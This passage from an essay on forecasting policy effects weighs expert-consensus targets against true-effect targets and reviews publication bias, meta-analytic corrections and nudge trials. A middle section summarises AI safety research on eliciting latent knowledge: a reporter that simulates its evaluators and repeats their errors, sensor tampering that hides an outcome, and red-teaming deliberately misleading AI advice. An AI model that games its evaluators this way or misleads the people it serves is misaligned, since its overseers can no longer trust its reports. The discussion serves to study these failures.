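Under the model's assumptions, each forecaster receives a separate, imperfect signal of θ, and these signals are centred on the true value. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then also their best guess about everyone else's average, so forecasters do best by reporting honestly, whatever the weights. If the whole group shares a bias B, the signals are centred on θ + B instead, and the outcome depends on who knows about the bias.

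If nobody knows the signal is biased, everyone reports it honestly. The groups agree and their scores are excellent, but every forecast is off by the bias, B, on average. Rewarding people for matching each other can't reveal this error.

If only one forecaster knows that the programme's expected effect is 0.05 SD, and everyone else puts it at 0.15 SD, the prize gives that forecaster a reason to report a less accurate figure. If the prize matters three times as much to them as the truth does, their best report is 0.125 SD, and a bigger prize would move it closer to 0.15 SD.

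Reciprocal scoring can cope with a bias, B, if all the forecasters know about it and know that the others know. Each expects the others to subtract B and so subtracts it too, provided they all care at least a little about the truth. If they care only about the prize, any shared adjustment will do, including none. When only a few forecasters have noticed the bias, reciprocal scoring discourages them from correcting it.

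Picking people with good records helps if those records come from questions that would have exposed the bias. Superforecasters earned theirs on elections, economic figures and other events with checkable outcomes. That feedback will have taught them a good deal about their own overconfidence but much less about whether published evaluations exaggerate policy effects, because tournaments rarely resolve such questions.

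The COVID-19 tournament included two forecasts that could be checked against outcomes, the death tolls expected for 2020 and 2021 without a sudden change of policy. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021, the forecasters expected about 110,000 deaths and put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. This is only one epidemic, and other projections for 2020 were similar, but it shows that a group chosen for accuracy can badly underestimate deaths while its two halves agree on how to rank thirteen policies.

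In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call scores based on other people's forecasts a silver standard, to be used cautiously alongside the gold standard of real outcomes. They would trust such scores only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict something that can be checked. They also suggest pairing every long-range question with a reciprocal version, so that forecasters get feedback within days instead of decades. Forecasters can learn from this feedback how well they understand one another, but they can't learn about an error they all share until the long-range question is resolved, which may never happen.

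## The case for aiming at the effect itself

A labour ministry that asks whether a training course works wants to know whether more people will have jobs because of it. A forecast of what labour economists will conclude in 2036 helps the ministry only if those economists turn out to be right. This is the starting argument for forecasting the effect itself, though most people who make it would accept that the economists' conclusion and the true effect are often close.

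Supporters of this approach worry mainly about cases where the experts' conclusion differs from the truth. Suppose developers have trained an AI model to predict the verdicts of a 2036 panel, and the ministry asks it whether the panel will be mistaken. If the panel's verdict decides every question, the answer is always no, because a panel doesn't endorse and reject the same conclusion. The model can still tell the ministry that today's economists are wrong if it predicts that they will change their minds by 2036, but it can't warn about an error that will last beyond then.

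### Two reporters with the same score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a similar problem in AI safety, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and pick plans for which it ends with the diamond on its pedestal. If a plan ends with the diamond gone and the camera tampered with, the video will still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the predictor must have computed somewhere that the plan involves tampering. This is latent knowledge, meaning information that the system uses but that people can't see in its output.

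The obvious solution is to add a second output, called the reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers train it on simple situations where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in complicated ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe. Both reporters give the same answers wherever the people who labelled the training questions were right, so their equal scores there give no reason to expect the honest reporter, the direct translator. The simulator scores better on the questions those people got wrong, because it reproduces their mistakes.

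*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, imagines someone asking such a simulator for a superintelligent insight. The simulator answers that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems, which delights the questioner. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* adds that simulating a human is only one of the wrong ways of reasoning that could fit all the training answers.

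Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the argument as theorems. Their evaluator can be a person or any other mechanism that scores answers, but it can't check an answer directly against something it doesn't observe. In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. Nobody recorded the sunshine, so the developers can only mark answers about sunshine against their own best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the value the AI itself considers most probable. An AI that reports sunshine on a cloudy day is therefore honest if it considered sunshine most probable.

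The first theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training in a pattern an AI can learn. With such an evaluator, every "robustly capable" AI, meaning one that gets the best possible score under any change of conditions, will simulate the evaluator. The second theorem covers evaluators that make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce a simulator if the method does not favor some robustly capable AIs over others, but the theorem gives no probability for this. It also does not rule out methods that look inside a model at how it reaches its answers. Friedl and colleagues hope others will develop such methods.

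### A field of experts as the judge

The same argument applies if a research field replaces the person watching the video. Suppose developers train a model on a field's conclusions about 100 policy questions, 90 of which are correct. A model that always reports the true effect scores 90, while a model that predicts the field's conclusions scores 100, so training favours the second. If the developers somehow find and remove the ten questions the field got wrong, both models get a perfect score, but they will still give different answers about the next policy that the field gets wrong.

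The first theorem applies only if the ten mistakes follow a pattern. Publication bias creates one, because most of the mistakes would be exaggerated effects in literatures made up of small studies. If the field's mistakes were rare and random, no model could learn to reproduce them, and the best single answer to each question would be the true one.

The comparison with the vault is also weaker because a model can predict a field's next meta-analysis by copying the last one, without estimating the true effect. The vault's predictor had to detect that someone had tampered with the camera in order to predict the video correctly. A model that only copies has no hidden estimate of the effect to elicit, so the honest answer to the ministry would be "I don't know."

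A model that predicts the results of several kinds of study is more likely to have useful information. If small published trials of a programme report effects of about 0.15 SD and large preregistered trials report about 0.05 SD, a model that predicts both well must have some information about how they differ. Language models learn from reports of both kinds, so they could plausibly have this information, though only experiments can show whether they do.

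Christiano and colleagues considered several better judges. In their first proposal, a person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator then labels the results, because they know about tampering that the observers miss. The equivalent for a research field is a set of questions that the published literature got wrong, where a large multi-laboratory replication later exposed the error. A model that predicts the original literature will get those questions wrong, but one that predicts the replicators will get them right and go on to repeat any error that the replicators share with everyone else.

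In a second proposal, AI assistants help the judges learn as much as possible. Training could still produce a simulator of the best-informed judges the developers could afford, and it would fail where the AI had information those judges lacked. In a third proposal, the judges adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos. That picture might contain nothing people could recognise as a diamond, in which case the judges couldn't label anything.

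The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes counterexamples to some of these ideas, including one in which training produces a disguised version of the bad reporter. Better judges still help, because a model that simulates a panel with fewer errors will itself make fewer errors.

### Training on results that need no verdict

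One way to aim at the effect is to train on questions whose answers don't depend on the field's judgement. Suppose the ministry has 500 places on a course and 1,000 applicants, and allocates the places by lottery. Two years later, tax records show who has a job. The difference in employment between applicants who were offered a place and those who weren't estimates the effect of the offer. Preregistered trials have a similar advantage because the researchers publish in advance what they will measure and how they will analyse it, so they have less room to pick out a striking result.

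Noise in a trial, like noise in the consensus, only makes it take longer to tell good forecasters from bad ones. The more serious weakness is that trials can answer only some kinds of question. Governments can assign course places by lottery but not whole tax systems, and trials often end after a few years. The lottery in the example also does not measure any jobs that participants took from other people. Developers therefore have to hope that what a model learns from questions that resolve will carry over to questions that never do.

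In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden discusses how developers might improve AI forecasts, which he divides by how soon the answer arrives. For the very near future, AI models could write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, forecast the answers and check them the next day. This would produce enough data for models to learn rules of thumb that nobody can put into words. For events one to twelve months away, he expects too little data for that, but developers could tell models to reason in different ways and see which lead to better forecasts.

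For forecasts beyond a year, he expects that developers will have no true answers to train on and will need feedback from people. They could use medium-range forecasting as a "lab" for finding out what feedback to give, by studying which arguments hold up and which ways of working with an AI lead people to accurate forecasts.

Finnveden wants this lab to produce lessons that people can understand. If arguments from analogy turn out to work badly, people can think about whether they should also work badly for a forty-year forecast. They couldn't do that with a 100,000-word prompt that improves scores for reasons nobody knows. He also suggests having a team make AI advice as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people who rely on it notice. If they don't, he would assume that a deceptive AI could mislead people about long-range forecasts too.

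His most ambitious proposal is to train a capable model without any data from the last 3 years, or the last 30, or possibly even the last 300. Developers could ask a model whose data ended in 1996 to forecast policy effects that later trials measured, and check its long-range accuracy immediately. They could also ask it what experts would conclude by 2026, and compare the two targets on the same questions.

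Dating the data is hard because news sites update old articles, and one added sentence can reveal how a story ended. Forethought describes how Halawi and colleagues let their system read only a small number of websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Mistaking a new page for an old one can leak the answer, while the opposite mistake only leaves the model with a little less to read. A model trained without any information from the last hundred years would need mostly synthetic text, and the AI models generating that text would themselves have been trained on information from those years. Another option is to train on everything in chronological order, which would produce models with many different cut-off dates. Finnveden warns that this might damage a model's abilities and would need small trials first.

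Even a perfect model of this kind could be tested only on policies whose effects somebody later measured. The problem from the vault also applies here, because a model trained on trial results might learn to predict those results rather than the policy's effects, and would then overlook displaced jobs, as trials do. Still, randomisation and preregistration remove two large sources of bias, so a model that predicts the results of good trials should usually be more useful to the ministry than one that predicts the published literature.

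Developers will probably have far more expert opinion than trial results to train on, and mixing the two causes a problem. Suppose they score 90% of a model's answers against the consensus and 10% against trials. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of question, and it predicts a consensus of 0.15 SD and a trial result of 0.05 SD, its best-scoring answer is 0.14 SD. If it can distinguish them, it will answer 0.15 SD to one kind and 0.05 SD to the other, and its answer to the ministry will depend on which kind the ministry's question resembles.

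Even when a model scores well, its developers may also learn little of what it knows. Finnveden gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developers would see only predicted share prices. For this reason, research on eliciting latent knowledge is among the projects he would most like to see.

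### Correcting the consensus for its bias

A second approach starts from the field's pooled estimate and subtracts an estimate of its bias. This uses the whole literature and works for questions that no trial will ever settle. The correction doesn't have to be exact. If the true bias is B and the analyst subtracts b, the squared error due to bias changes from B² to (B − b)², which is smaller whenever b is between zero and 2B. With a bias of 0.10 SD, any correction between 0 and 0.20 SD reduces this error, while a correction in the wrong direction always increases it.

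But people can disagree about b. Suppose the pooled estimate for a programme is 0.15 SD. One analyst looks at large replications of similar programmes and subtracts 0.10. Another thinks this literature is more careful than most and subtracts 0.03. Their corrected estimates are 0.05 and 0.12 SD. If a ministry wants an effect of at least 0.10 SD, the first analyst would tell it to decline the programme and the second would tell it to buy.

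The two analysts may agree about every published study, but they can't detect a bias shared by all of those studies from the studies alone. To correct for it, they need evidence from elsewhere, such as replications in neighbouring fields, or assumptions about which results journals reject. How well these corrections work has to be tested, and any correction borrowed from another literature assumes that the two literatures are alike.

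Corrections also go out of date. If researchers begin to preregister their studies and the bias falls to 0.02 SD, subtracting the old 0.10 SD leaves an error of 0.08 SD in the other direction. And anyone who dislikes a finding can argue for a bigger correction. One safeguard is to set the rule for calculating corrections before anyone knows which policies it will favour, much as researchers preregister a trial's analysis.

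A model trained on corrected estimates will learn to predict the correction procedure's output, including its mistakes. This is an improvement if the procedure is less biased than the literature, but the developers still have to show that it is less biased.

### Reporting two numbers

A forecaster could also report both forecasts side by side. In this invented example, a ministry is choosing among three school programmes and again wants an effect of at least 0.10 SD.

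| Programme | Forecast of the effect | Forecast of the pooled estimate in 2036 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring | 0.13 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.01 SD |
| Homework app | 0.05 SD | 0.15 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Teacher coaching | 0.13 SD | 0.06 SD | −0.07 SD |

The ministry would buy the tutoring and the app if it had only the consensus forecasts, and the tutoring and the coaching if it had only the effect forecasts. With both, it can see that buying the tutoring makes sense whether or not it trusts the forecaster's opinion of the literature, but that its decisions on the app and the coaching depend on that trust.

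The ministry can then ask the forecaster for reasons. They might say that the companies selling the app paid for most of its trials and published only the good results. For the coaching, they might say that coached teachers shared their new materials with colleagues in the comparison group, which made the measured difference too small.

These explanations are testable. If the forecaster is right about the app, a large independent trial should find an effect of about 0.05 SD, while new company trials should keep finding about 0.15 SD. The gap also helps the ministry decide where to spend its research money, because a new trial of the app could easily change its decision, whereas a new trial of the tutoring is less likely to.

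In 2036 the ministry will be able to check the second column. If it is accurate, it will show that the forecaster understands how the field works, but this is only weak evidence that the first column is accurate, because a person can know exactly what experts will conclude without knowing whether it is true. Readers may well trust the unchecked numbers too much because the checked ones were so good.

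For yes-or-no verdicts, the forecaster should also estimate the chance that the field's verdict will be wrong. Otherwise, two matching forecasts can make the verdict seem more reliable than it is, as in the earlier example, where both forecasts were 80% but the chance of a wrong verdict was 16%.

If developers train a model to report both a consensus forecast and an effect forecast, they can still score only the consensus forecast on most questions. The model might then learn to produce the effect forecast by habit, for instance by taking a third off every pooled estimate because the people rating its answers like some scepticism. Developers could check for this by including literatures where large trials have confirmed the pooled estimate. The model's two forecasts should be almost the same for those literatures.

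### Scoring against something nobody can see

People who favour the consensus target reply that nobody can score a forecast against a truth that nobody can see, so every "truth" target is some other group's judgement. People chose what the trial would measure, analysed the data, and decided that the trial was good enough to count.

This is correct, but it doesn't follow that all judges are equally good substitutes for the truth. A trial's result is the true effect plus an error. If that error averages zero whatever the forecaster knows, the score still rewards the best estimate of the true effect, even though the scorer never sees it.

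The argument depends on the error averaging zero. A lottery gives a good reason to think that it does, because drawing lots doesn't favour applicants who would have found work anyway. That reason would still hold if every labour economist rejected the result. There is no comparable reason to expect the error in a panel's verdict to average zero, because its members have all read the same literature.

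The reply is stronger when trials go wrong. If many people drop out, or if the tax records miss cash jobs, the error may no longer average zero, and somebody has to judge how much this matters. There is usually no trial for effects on a whole economy over decades, so the choice is between a score that may reward a shared mistake and no score.

A question about an effect has an answer even when nobody can score it, as long as the question specifies the outcome, the population and the period. Christiano and colleagues similarly limited their problem to plain facts about the world, such as whether a diamond is in a room. A forecaster can give an honest best estimate of such a fact even if nobody ever checks it. Friedl and colleagues define honesty by what the AI believes, so their definition doesn't require the evaluator to know the truth.

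### What developers and governments ask for

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the AI developer Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training them. It treats calibration as part of honesty, and states that Claude's confidence should follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies.

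So a Claude model shouldn't simply repeat an agency's view. This is closer to the effect target than to the consensus target, but it doesn't settle the choice between them, because an agency can lag behind its own field. A model that followed the field's latest meta-analysis over an outdated agency's view would also be putting evidence ahead of an official position.

Anthropic also wants Claude, by default, to avoid sharing personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, though it may discuss the arguments. It can be unclear which of these two instructions applies to a question about a policy's effects. How many jobs a minimum wage will eliminate is a factual question, but many people will hear any answer as a political opinion.

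OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* gives "Seek the truth together" as one of its principles. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, which include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie". A model could follow both of these while forecasting either expert opinion or the effect itself, as long as it made clear which. It would mislead the ministry if it presented a forecast of expert opinion as its own estimate of the effect.

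In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". To meet the first, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The order doesn't provide a procedure for deciding what is true when experts disagree, or when they agree and may be wrong.

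## How far pooled estimates lie from the true effect

The choice between the two targets matters only if pooled estimates are often wrong in a predictable direction, and far more if the bias is large. Researchers have tried to measure the bias by comparing pooled estimates with large preregistered replications and by searching published results for statistical signs of missing studies. Replications are the better check, but they exist for only a few topics, most of them in psychology.

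### Why small studies exaggerate more

When journals favour significant results, how much published studies exaggerate an effect depends on their statistical power, the chance that a study finds a significant result if the effect is real. Suppose a programme has a true effect of 0.20 SD and journals print only significant positive results.

| People in each group | Standard error | Power | Average published estimate |
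|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 SD | 17% | 0.50 SD |
| 200 | 0.10 SD | 52% | 0.28 SD |
| 800 | 0.05 SD | 98% | 0.20 SD |

To be significant, an estimate has to reach about 0.39 SD with 50 people in each group, but only about 0.10 SD with 800.

Real journals print some null results too. Suppose researchers run 1,000 of the smallest studies. About 169 of them find a significant positive effect, averaging 0.50 SD, and the other 831 average 0.14 SD. If journals print all of the first group and a fifth of the second, the pooled estimate is 0.32 SD. An analyst who knew the one-in-five rate could recover the true 0.20 SD by counting each printed study from the second group five times, but in practice nobody knows the rate.

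Researchers can also bias their results before a journal sees them, for example by measuring several outcomes and reporting only the one that showed an effect. *Robust Bayesian meta‐analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey estimating that about 78% of researchers had not reported all the outcomes they measured and about 36% had stopped collecting data once they had a significant result. The paper adds that other researchers think these estimates are too high.

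### Fifteen topics in psychology

In a multi-laboratory replication, many laboratories run the same preregistered experiment and report every result, so neither journals nor researchers can filter out the disappointing ones. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2019), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, found 15 topics in psychology that had both a replication of this kind and a meta-analysis. One was whether imagining a conversation with a member of another social group makes people more willing to meet members of that group.

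The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of the 15 topics, and the meta-analyses' estimates were on average almost three times as large. In an earlier draft, Kvarven and colleagues used 17 pairs, covering more than 1,200 effect sizes and 370,000 participants, and found about the same ratio.

Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the 15 pairs and found that, taking the replications as correct, the pooled estimates were too high by an average of 0.26 SD. Their figures imply averages of about 0.42 SD for the meta-analyses and 0.16 SD for the replications. The replications found no significant effect for seven of the topics, but the conventional meta-analyses had found a significant effect for all seven.

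These 15 topics are not a random sample of psychology, let alone of policy research. Replicating an experiment in dozens of laboratories takes a lot of work, so researchers may be more likely to do it for findings that are famous or that they already doubt. The figure of three is therefore a poor guide to how much a meta-analysis of job training exaggerates the effect.

### How much of the gap publication bias explains

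Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*. They agreed that the gap was real, but not that it undermines meta-analysis or that publication bias fully explains it.

They first showed that topics with larger pooled estimates also tended to have larger replication estimates. The correlation was 0.72, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.90. If the published literature contained nothing but false positives, there would be no reason to expect any correlation. They also fitted a line for predicting the replication from the meta-analysis:

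replication estimate = −0.18 + 0.80 × pooled estimate

This line turns a pooled estimate of 0.30 SD into 0.06 SD and one of 0.60 SD into 0.30 SD. Dividing both by three would give 0.10 and 0.20 SD. On these topics, subtracting a roughly constant amount fits better than dividing by a constant, although 15 points are too few to be sure. If the pattern held for school programmes, a ministry could rely on pooled estimates to rank them, but the estimates would badly overstate the effects of the weaker ones.

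Part of the gap may also arise because a meta-analysis averages many versions of an experiment, some with larger effects than others, while a multi-laboratory replication usually tests one version. Lewis and colleagues estimated the spread of true effects within each meta-analysis after removing chance variation. For the median topic, 20% of those effects were no larger than the replication's estimate. The figure would be 50% for a replication in the middle of the spread, so the replications were low but often within the range the meta-analyses covered.

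To test for publication bias, they calculated a worst-case estimate. They discarded every significant positive result, because journals might have printed those results only because they were significant, and pooled the rest. In the example of 1,000 small studies, this would give 0.14 SD, below the true 0.20 SD. The worst-case estimate should therefore be too low if journals select only on significance and direction.

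Lewis and colleagues could run this test on 13 of the topics. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17 SD, but eight of the 13 estimates were still above the replication's estimate, and 12 were still above zero. They concluded that even severe publication bias was unlikely to explain the whole gap.

This conclusion depends on journals treating all non-significant results alike. If editors are more willing to print a result that just misses significance than one near zero, the published non-significant studies will also tend to overstate the effect, and the worst-case estimate can still be too high. Lewis and colleagues argue that their assumption fits the evidence on how journals select studies. But Bartoš and colleagues point out that methods based on similar assumptions often correct too little on real data, even though they do well in simulations that build in those assumptions. The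 worst-case test weakens the case that publication bias explains everything, but doesn't rule it out.

Lewis and colleagues suggest that the original experiments may really have had larger effects. Two of them had seen something similar in their own work on how people learn categories. Their first replication found an effect of 0.17 SD, compared with 1.49 SD in the original study. They then removed several small differences in method over four more replications, the last of which found 0.71 SD.

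Researchers may also fit their materials to their participants. In the original study of imagined conversations, non-Muslim British students imagined talking to a British Muslim. Later studies in the meta-analysis chose groups that made sense locally. In the replication, participants at 34 of the 35 sites imagined talking to a Muslim, even though the sites were in nine countries where attitudes to Muslims probably differ. Lewis and colleagues also suspect that a team testing its own idea takes more care over the details than one following someone else's instructions.

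If they are right, some of the gap isn't bias, because the meta-analysis estimated the effect of a carefully fitted version and the replication estimated the effect of a standard one. A ministry that plans to send the same materials to every school should still give more weight to the replication's estimate.

The evidence for these explanations is mixed. *Heterogeneity in Direct Replications in Psychology and Its Association With Effect Size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020) examined 68 effects from 13 multi-laboratory projects and found no significant variation between laboratories for 48 of them. Running the same experiment in a different laboratory therefore seems to change the result little in most cases, though the study didn't test what happens when researchers adapt the materials.

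The imagined-conversation example is also ambiguous. In online notes, chabefer corrected the 15 datasets for publication bias, and on this topic the corrected estimate was indistinguishable from the replication's. But the correction discounts small studies, so it would give the same result if those studies were just better tailored to their participants.

### How well the corrections work

Trim and fill, a common method of correcting for publication bias, starts from a plot of each study's estimate against its precision. If the plot is lopsided, the method removes some small studies with large effects and adds imaginary ones with small effects until the plot is symmetrical. In simulations on the blog Data Colada, this generally failed to remove publication bias. The method can also adjust the estimate when there is no publication bias.

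Selection models estimate how much less likely journals are to publish nonsignificant results than significant ones, then give more weight to the nonsignificant results that were published. This is the same correction as counting some studies five times in the earlier example, except that selection models have to infer the weight from the published results.

A third method, PET-PEESE, uses the fact that small studies exaggerate more. It fits a line or a curve relating each study's estimate to its standard error, and extends it to a standard error of zero to predict the result of an infinitely large study. If the true effect is zero and journals print only significant positive results, the average published estimate is proportional to the standard error, so a straight line extends correctly to zero. If there is a real effect, a curve works better. The true effect in the first table is 0.20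 SD. The curve gives 0.18 SD and the straight line gives 0.11 SD when they are fitted to the table's three rows with more weight on the precise studies. PET-PEESE first tests for an effect with the straight line, and switches to the curve if there seems to be one.

Kvarven and colleagues tried all three methods on their 15 topics and concluded that none substantively improved the results. Bartoš and colleagues repeated the test with more methods, including their own, RoBMA, which fits 36 statistical models with different assumptions about the effect and the bias, then averages them, giving more weight to models that predicted the data well. The table shows some of their results, which assume that the replications are correct.

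| Correction | Average estimate as a multiple of the replications' | Average excess | Typical error on one topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.59 | 0.26 SD | 0.31 SD |
| Trim and fill | 2.32 | 0.21 SD | 0.26 SD |
| Selection model | 2.19 | 0.20 SD | 0.25 SD |
| PET-PEESE | 1.31 | 0.05 SD | 0.26 SD |
| RoBMA | 1.16 | 0.03 SD | 0.16 SD |

The last column is the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight than small ones. It helps to explain why researchers disagree about whether corrections work. *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations* (Stanley, Doucouliagos and Havranek, 2025) counts the same comparison as a success for PET-PEESE, because its average bias was only about 0.05 SD. In the paper's simulations, PET-PEESE also nearly eliminated publication bias under conditions typical of psychology. But in the comparison, it replaced errors that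 were mostly in one direction with errors in both, and its typical error on a single topic was 0.26 SD, not much better than the 0.31 SD from making no correction.

In chabefer's notes, the curve alone brought the estimates for most topics closer to the replication result. But for one topic, the larger studies had found larger effects. Under the method, this pattern implies that imprecise results with large effects are missing, so the correction raised an estimate that was already too high.

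RoBMA did best overall, though its own developers ran the comparison. Its typical error of 0.16 SD was still as large as the average effect in the replications, and for 12 of the 15 topics it found no strong evidence for or against an effect. A tournament organiser could use it to estimate how biased a large group of literatures is, but should be much more careful about using it to score a forecast on a single literature.

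Bartoš and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine experiments that the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011, which seemed to show that people can sense the future. Almost nobody believes this, so a good correction should reduce the effect to about zero. Under an early version of RoBMA, which assumed that journals favour significant results in either direction, the data were 98 times as probable if the effect was real as if it was not. When the developers added models in which journals favour only positive results, this ratio fell to about 2. Under the method based on study size alone, the data were about 4 times as probable if there was no effect.

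The final version, which averages all these models, comes out slightly against precognition, by about 2 to 1. Averaging gives analysts less freedom to pick the method that supports the answer they want. They still have to choose which models to include, and here that choice decided whether the evidence for precognition looked overwhelming or worthless.

### Economics and other fields

Economists have few multi-laboratory replications to compare published estimates with, so they rely mostly on evidence from within the literature. Ioannidis, Stanley and Doucouliagos (2017), in *The Power of Bias in Economics Research*, surveyed 159 areas of economics containing about 64,000 estimates. Median power was 18% or less, about the same as for the smallest studies in the first table. Where they could, they averaged only the estimates with at least 80% power and compared the rest of the literature with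 that average. By this measure, nearly 80% of the reported effects were exaggerated, typically by a factor of two, and about a third by a factor of four or more.

Their benchmark removes much of the exaggeration that comes from low power, but not errors that large studies share with small ones. These errors can be serious in economics, because many studies aren't experiments. A study of a million workers can have excellent power, but its estimate of a training course's effect may still partly reflect the motivation of the people who chose to take it.

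In *Footprint of publication selection bias on meta‐analyses in medicine*, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) compared meta-analyses in medicine with those in three other fields, before and after correcting for publication bias. The "chance of an effect" below is the probability that an effect exists.

| Field | Chance of an effect, before and after | Median effect size, before and after |
|---|---|---|
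| Economics | 99.9% → 29.7% | 0.20 → 0.07 SD |
| Psychology | 98.9% → 55.7% | 0.37 → 0.26 SD |
| Environmental sciences | 99.8% → 70.7% | 0.62 → 0.43 SD |
| Medicine | 38.0% → 29.7% | 0.24 → 0.13 SD |

The correction shrinks the median effect in psychology by a factor of about 1.4, far less than the factor of almost three in the replication comparison. Perhaps the pooled estimates for the 15 replicated topics were unusually exaggerated, or perhaps the method corrects too little in psychology as a whole. Nobody can tell which without replications of more typical topics.

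In economics the median effect shrinks by a factor of almost three, but not every pooled estimate should be divided by three. Card and colleagues, for example, tested evaluations of job programmes and found no significant publication bias. A forecaster who starts from the average for economics should adjust it when there is evidence about the particular literature.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for instance by enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, or by telling late taxpayers that most people have already paid. Governments have set up more than 200 "nudge units" to design and test such changes. Nudges are a rare case in which a large academic literature, a corrected version of that literature and a big set of government trials all cover the same broad type of policy.

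*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and estimated an average effect of 0.43 SD. The first published version gave 0.45 SD, which the paper described as "small to medium". According to Collins's *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman replied that an effect of this size would be huge, and implausible for such small interventions.

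Mertens and colleagues reported moderate publication bias. Their sensitivity analysis put the effect as low as 0.08 SD if the bias was severe, but they thought the evidence for severe bias was only partial and left that case out of most of their analysis. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) applied RoBMA to the same data. The average effect fell to 0.04 SD with every estimate included, and to 0.11 SD with only the most precise estimate from each study.

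The title of their paper slightly overstates these results. In the first analysis, the data were about equally probable whether or not there was an average effect. In the second, they were about three times as probable if there was an average effect, which is weak evidence that nudges work. The estimate also depended on the type of nudge. For nudges that provide information, it fell from 0.25 SD to zero. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it fell from 0.58 SD to 0.12 or 0.23 SD, depending on the analysis.

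Other critics objected to having a single average at all. The average effect of a pension default and a poster about healthy eating describes neither intervention. Data Colada used this meta-analysis as a typical example of the problems with pooling very different studies, and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) made the same objection.

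*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with the full record of government trials from two large American nudge units, which covers 126 randomised trials and 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

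These figures imply that about 17.5% of people in the units' comparison groups took the action. A yes-or-no outcome at that rate has a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points, so an increase of 1.4 points is roughly 0.04 SD. This matches the lower of the two estimates from Maier and colleagues, but the trials tested different nudges, so the match supports that estimate less than it seems to.

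Suppose that in 2020 a benefits agency was planning to send a reminder letter to 100,000 people who hadn't claimed money they were owed. A perfect consensus forecast, scored against the average in academic journals, would have been 8.7 percentage points, or 8,700 extra claims. A forecaster trying to predict the letter's actual effect would have done better to start from 1.4 points, or 1,400 claims. At 50p a letter, each extra claim would cost about £6 on the first forecast and £36 on the second. If the agency were willing to pay up to £20 per extra claim, it would send the letters if it relied on the first forecast but not if it relied on the second.

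DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and practitioners to predict the units' results, and reported the predictions in the 2020 version of the paper. Most forecasters overestimated the effects, but nudge practitioners were almost perfectly calibrated. So at least some people could tell in advance that nudges run by government units would have much smaller effects than the journals suggested. Practitioners may have seen more of the failed trials that publication bias keeps out of journals.

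The 1.4 points are still an imperfect estimate of the academic nudges' true effect, because academic researchers often nudge people in person, while government units tend to send letters. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by low power, explains about 70% of the 7.3-point gap between the two averages, and that differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. About 5.1 points of the academic average would then be bias, and the academic nudges' true average effect would be about 3.6 points. An agency that could copy those nudges closely should therefore expect more than 1.4 points.

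The units' own average may also be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, point out that when the record of trials is complete, no one can hide a whole trial, but researchers can still choose which of its results to report. They fitted models with and without selective reporting to the 241 nudges in the units' trials. The models with selective reporting fitted better, by about 3 to 1 in the most flexible comparison. Under these models, results showing that a nudge had backfired seemed the most likely to be missing.

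The same researchers checked 32 analysis plans from one of the units against its final reports. Twenty-eight of the plans didn't specify a sample size, and 14 of the 22 reports with planned robustness checks left out the results of those checks. They stress that the plans weren't detailed enough to rule out misreporting, but that this doesn't show that anyone misreported a trial.

A 2020 forecast of the field's 2022 estimate could have been scored against either of two numbers. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the estimates of 0.43 SD and 0.04 SD, from the same studies, less than seven months apart. The winning forecast would have depended on whether the organisers had said in advance that they would use a corrected estimate.

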